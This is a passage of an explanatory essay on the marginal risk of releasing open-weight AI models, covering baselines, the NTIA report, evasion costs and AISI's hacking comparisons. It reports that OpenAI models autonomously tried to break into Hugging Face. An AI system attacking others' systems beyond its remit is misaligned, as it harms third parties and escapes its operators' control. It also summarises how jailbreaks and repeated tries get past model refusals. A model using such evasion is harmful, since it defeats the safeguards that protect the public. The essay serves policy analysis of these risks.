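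Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for making such assumptions explicit, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
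5. Work out how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its framework for assessing marginal risk and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models increase risk.

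In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers looking for vulnerabilities already had automated tools, there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with open models, and defenders could run the same searches with better access to their own systems. Photo-editing software had long made fake sexual images possible, but an adapted open model let people without editing skills produce them on a laptop, and the developer could not enforce any restrictions.

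Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about cybersecurity depended on the models of the time. They assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By July 2026, an open model could carry out a complete attack on a small simulated company network. More broadly, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

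### What to compare a release with

Three baselines are common: a world without AI assistants, the closed models people can already use, and the open models they can already download. The table applies them to the 200-answer project, which 100 people start each year and keep trying for 30 days on average. With the new open model, about 5.0 of them succeed.

| What people already have | Successes a year without the new open model | Successes the release adds |
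|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| A hosted model with working safeguards | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| A hosted model with a published, unpatched jailbreak | 5.1 | none |
| An equally capable open model | 5.0 | none |

The same weights can therefore add a great deal of risk or none, depending on the baseline. Comparison with a baseline without AI measures the combined effect of every model on the market. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes this comparison for scenarios ranging from phishing to ransomware. It first estimates the risk with no significant use of AI, then the risk if every attacker uses AI fully. This comparison is useful to a government deciding how much to spend on defence, but it cannot show how much of the increase in risk comes from one release.

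*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also lists human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use, so two companies can both report a small marginal risk and mean very different things.

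The unit used to measure marginal risk matters as well as the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### How the US government used the idea

The most prominent official use of marginal risk is in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and the risk from open models already in circulation.

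Because a risk must meet all three conditions, this test in effect compares a release with the highest of the three baselines. In the table above, one unpatched jailbreak on a comparable hosted model would reduce the marginal risk of the new weights to zero.

NTIA used marginal risk to avoid placing stricter rules on open models than on other systems with similar risks and benefits. A release can add no marginal risk because the alternatives are already dangerous. NTIA did not conclude that such a release would be safe, and it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

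The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and measure how long open models take to match closed ones. It also recognised that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after its weights were public.

### The argument that people can jailbreak hosted models anyway

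One common argument for releasing weights runs as follows:

1. Anyone who tries often enough can get a hosted model to answer harmful requests.
2. Determined users therefore already have the model's dangerous capabilities.
3. Releasing the weights of a similar model therefore adds little risk.

The best-of-N results, such as the 89% attack success rate against GPT-4o within 10,000 tries, support the opening claim only for a model with no safeguard besides refusals and no limit on tries.

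Even with no limit on tries, a user who can get most requests answered may still be unable to complete a misuse project. If a project needs 50 particular answers and each has an independent 89% chance of being obtainable, the user has only a 0.3% chance of getting all 50. The chance of completing the project is higher than that, because people can work around some missing answers.

Hosted access amounts to having the capability only if evasion is also cheap, goes unnoticed and keeps working. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost range from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. The argument is therefore much stronger for some hosted models than for others, and anyone relying on it for a release decision should name the hosted model they mean.

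Large searches, such as the one that took 660,000 queries, are also hard to hide and can use up thousands of accounts. And a jailbreak may soon stop working if the provider patches it.

How far these obstacles matter depends on the user. The table compares a well-defended hosted service with open weights of similar capability.

| User | Access through the hosted service | What open weights would add |
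|---|---|---|
| State agency or large company | Staff can develop jailbreaks and replace accounts in bulk | Little extra access, but privacy and the freedom to retrain the model |
| Skilled person working alone | Possible, but a patch or ban can undo weeks of work | Access that nobody can withdraw |
| Novice with a published jailbreak | Easy until the provider patches it | Little at first, and much more after the patch |
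| Novice without one | Slow, with few replacement accounts | A great deal, if they can run the model or find a permissive host |

The argument holds best for skilled and well-funded users, and fails for most people who lack skill, money or accounts. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers too often leave such differences implicit, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the expected misuser before testing a model: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test by experts who have months measures a different risk from a test by novices who have two weeks.

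Open weights also make it much easier for skilled users to pass their access on to others. Novices can keep using an altered open model indefinitely, whereas a published jailbreak for a hosted model helps them only until the provider blocks it. Experts' existing ability to jailbreak a hosted model is therefore weak evidence of how much releasing the weights would help everyone else.

Experts also gain from having the weights, because they can train the model further on dangerous material, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it after retraining, and a closed model by what it does as the provider runs it.

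Supporters of open release are right that a closed model is not automatically safe. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that it is, and recommend examining how good the hosted safeguards are. But if a jailbreak gives almost anyone a dangerous capability, that may mean the hosted service is too risky to offer in its present form, rather than that open release is acceptable. This argument for open release also weakens whenever providers improve their filters, because the marginal risk of open weights then rises even though the open model has not changed.

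### The argument that comparable open models already exist

A different argument is that people can already download models and run them without safeguards, so releasing a new open model that is no more capable than those gives misusers nothing they lack. By the same argument, adding another filter to a hosted model achieves little, because misusers can switch to an open one.

This reasoning avoids the weak points of the argument from jailbreaks, because people really can evade safeguards on open weights with little effort, in private and repeatedly. But it depends on whether the available open models are good enough for the project.

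The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then matched each open model with the closed model that had performed about as well.

| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Gap between releases |
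|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

In the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the top model even when it was released. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. It estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

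The open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated tries got past the refusal. AISI probably underestimated the open models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Some open models were also far cheaper. A network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek runs didn't get as far, so it is fairer to compare each pair of models on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task where GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 where DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running the weights privately may cost more or less.

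At those prices, a user could make about 45 tries with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A success costs c/p on average, so on a similar task the open model would be cheaper per success if its chance of success on each try were more than about 1/45 of Opus 4.5's. A low price can therefore make up for a much lower success rate, provided the user can check the results and failed tries do no harm.

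### What the open models could not do

AISI's method compares each open model with older closed ones, so it measures how long the closed models' lead lasts. At a given moment, that lead can be large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. One test asked models to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

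The network attack showed a smaller difference. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs, and the best closed models did so in six or seven of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, someone with the weights would need ten runs on average for one success, compared with fewer than two on the best closed models. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice a failed attack and block the next one.

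Repeated tries can therefore narrow the gap on tasks where an open model sometimes succeeds, but they do little on tasks where it almost never does. In July 2026, hosted safeguards still restricted access to some capabilities, for example the browser exploits. The two institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, while the public got versions with the safeguards on.

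That protection did not last long for every task. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers Moonshot's next model, which the company announced in October and released as open weights in November. The model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same while open models had become more capable. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, but it still performed as well as the best closed systems of early summer.

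How far open models trail also depends on the subject, so a single figure for the gap can be badly wrong for a particular threat. AISI says that its hacking results support no conclusions about other fields. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of general programming, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, so an open model had nearly caught up on that test. In biology, Zhang notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in 2025.

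### The cheapest route to enough capability

A misuser has no reason to use the best model if a weaker one will do. For a project that requires capability k and m answers, the cost to a well-informed user is

cost(k) = the lowest value of F + mc/p among all models with capability of at least k,

where F, c and p depend on the model and on how the user reaches it. Raising the cost of one route changes the total only if that route was the cheapest. Below the level of the best open model, the cheapest route usually runs through open weights, and hosted safeguards make little difference. Between that level and the closed frontier, every route runs through a hosted service, so safeguards there set the price.

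In the 200-answer project, the protection can disappear quickly. Without safeguards on the hosted model, 5.1 people succeed each year. The table adds open models of different quality, and people can choose the fastest route. A weaker open model leaves the user with more work.

| Time the project takes with the best open model | Successes a year with two hours of hosted evasion per answer | With four hours |
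|---|---|---|
| No useful open model | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 60 days | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 days | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 21 days | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If a mediocre open model is available, the hosted model's safeguards still prevent most of the misuse that would otherwise succeed, because the open model is a poor substitute. Doubling the time it takes to evade them prevents no more, since everyone who would face the longer delay has already switched to the open model. Once the open model is nearly as good as the hosted one, the safeguards prevent almost no misuse.

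The argument from existing open models therefore holds for improvements to a hosted safeguard that is already stricter than the alternatives, but not for abandoning the safeguard or releasing a better open model. If the best existing open model takes 60 days and a new one takes 21, the release raises the number of successes from 1.4 to 5.0.

Marginal risk also depends on which other hosted services are available. A strict filter on one service adds little protection if a rival with similar capabilities can be jailbroken for $58. Strong safeguards therefore matter most when a provider's model is clearly more capable than any other model the public can use.

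Users do not always find the easiest route. The largest open models are hard to run. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and at one byte each it would fill three of the eight-chip servers described earlier, at about $120 an hour. Most people would need a host. Many will also start with the chatbot they know. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. Hosted safeguards can therefore still affect people who could have used an open model, although they evidently did not stop these militants.

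### When each release becomes the next baseline

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large increase in risk. If each new open model adds 5% to the total risk, the total roughly doubles after 14 releases. A rule that rejects any release adding more than 10% would allow all 14 if each were compared with the one before it, but would reject the second if the increase were measured from the level before the first.

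*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected. Tse and colleagues, whose framework uses comparisons with existing models, acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

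GovAI found that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Google DeepMind's framework for letting the company justify deploying a model because it adds little risk relative to competitors. This reasoning can be sound for each company, since someone intent on misuse would use the competitor's model instead. But if several companies have such a clause, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the possibility that companies count models their competitors have not yet released, and that each behaves recklessly because it expects the others to.

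A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but compared with a world without AI, a new open model may appear to add a great deal of risk that people would face anyway. Refusing to release it would then give up its benefits for little gain in safety. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by using a fixed baseline to judge whether total risk has become unacceptable and a current one to judge whether withholding this particular model would reduce it.

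### What a few months of delay are worth

AISI considers hosted safeguards useful even if open models reach every capability within months, because the gap gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without safeguards.

Delay has some value even if nobody prepares. In the 200-answer project, open weights add 4.0 successes a year compared with a well-defended hosted service, so a delay of four to seven months prevents 1.3 to 2.3 successes. If defenders use the time well, they also reduce successes in every later year, which could matter far more.

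How much defenders can do in seven months depends on the threat. A software company can fix a vulnerability in days, although its customers may take much longer to install the update. Vaccines, laboratory controls and screening of DNA orders usually take longer than that to develop or extend. A short delay therefore seems more useful against hacking than against biological threats, where the length of the delay matters less than whether the capability becomes freely available at all.

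The delay helps only defenders who can use the closed models, so a small company without approved access may get no head start.

### Open models in the hands of defenders

Open weights can give such defenders tools that no provider can block or withdraw. Tse and colleagues note that security teams investigating an attack can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI models autonomously tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

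Open weights also benefit researchers. Some studies of how models work internally require the weights, and AISI uses open models in part of its safety research. Independent researchers can keep using a particular version and repeat each other's experiments, whereas a hosted provider may retire a model at any time.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risks is a separate question from how large the marginal risk is. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not enough on its own for making release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model. It also covers only threats that people have already identified.

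Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is particularly uncertain in cybersecurity. Kapoor and colleagues expected it to favour defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Zhang is more doubtful, because defenders have to guard against every weakness when an attacker needs only one, and they cannot yet fully trust AI tools in their most important systems. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Both could be right about different organisations, since a large technology company can check and repair its software continuously but a small hospital may run the same unpatched system for years.

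### If one developer holds back

Withholding one model may do little to prevent misuse if another developer publishes a similar one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Withholding a model's weights delays open access to its capabilities only until another developer releases a comparable or better open model. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking when Z.AI released it in June 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2, by 27 July. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the delay would have been less than two months. Withholding a model that was already behind the best open one would have caused no delay.

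The risk of misuse falls much more if several developers hold back their models than if only one does. Suppose a misuser can try three models, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 99.2%. Removing any one model lowers that chance only to 96%, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds about three percentage points, even though removing all three would lower it to zero.

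*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to marginal risk partly because institutions can use it to justify risks that would otherwise be unacceptable. The example shows why this objection has merit, but the objection applies to judging a collective result by individual contributions. A developer deciding what to do still needs to know how much difference its own choice would make.

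A regulator or an agreement between developers can address the total risk instead. Anthropic's chief executive has taken a similar position. Semafor reports that he thinks open models "potentially present a higher risk", but that safety tests should cover all powerful models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on its open competitors, though a requirement to test every powerful model would also apply to its own.

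### Release tests tied to the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the effort developers put into testing an open model should depend on how it compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. An open model that matches them would go through standard tests and follow shared safety guidance. One well below them would need only simplified tests and industry self-regulation.

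The proposal follows from the argument that misusers take the easiest route. An open model more capable than every closed one would give them capabilities they could not get elsewhere, while a weak model would give them little. The proposal also keeps the burden low for small developers, whose models are rarely near the frontier.

Comparing an open model with the closed frontier is a weak test of marginal risk because it measures what models can do, while marginal risk depends on what people can get them to do. A closed model with strong safeguards may have capabilities that hardly any misuser can reach. An open model slightly below it would count as behind the frontier but still make those capabilities available to everyone. A better comparison would use the closed model with its safeguards on, and include the time and money a misuser would need to get past them.

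The faster closed models improve, the more dangerous an open model can be while still counting as far behind them. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, yet it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. Judged only by that gap, it might have qualified for the lightest tests.

Tse and colleagues partly answer this with limits that do not depend on other models. Under their framework, a developer would suspend a release if the model crossed a "red line" for a threat such as biological weapons or hacking. The thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones because nobody can add safeguards to an open model after its release. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes frontier open models itself, and developers like it would decide whether to suspend a release.

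The framework recommends a staged release for models that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unacceptable. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. This gave defenders some time with the model before everyone else had it, but could not stop people from altering it once the weights were public.
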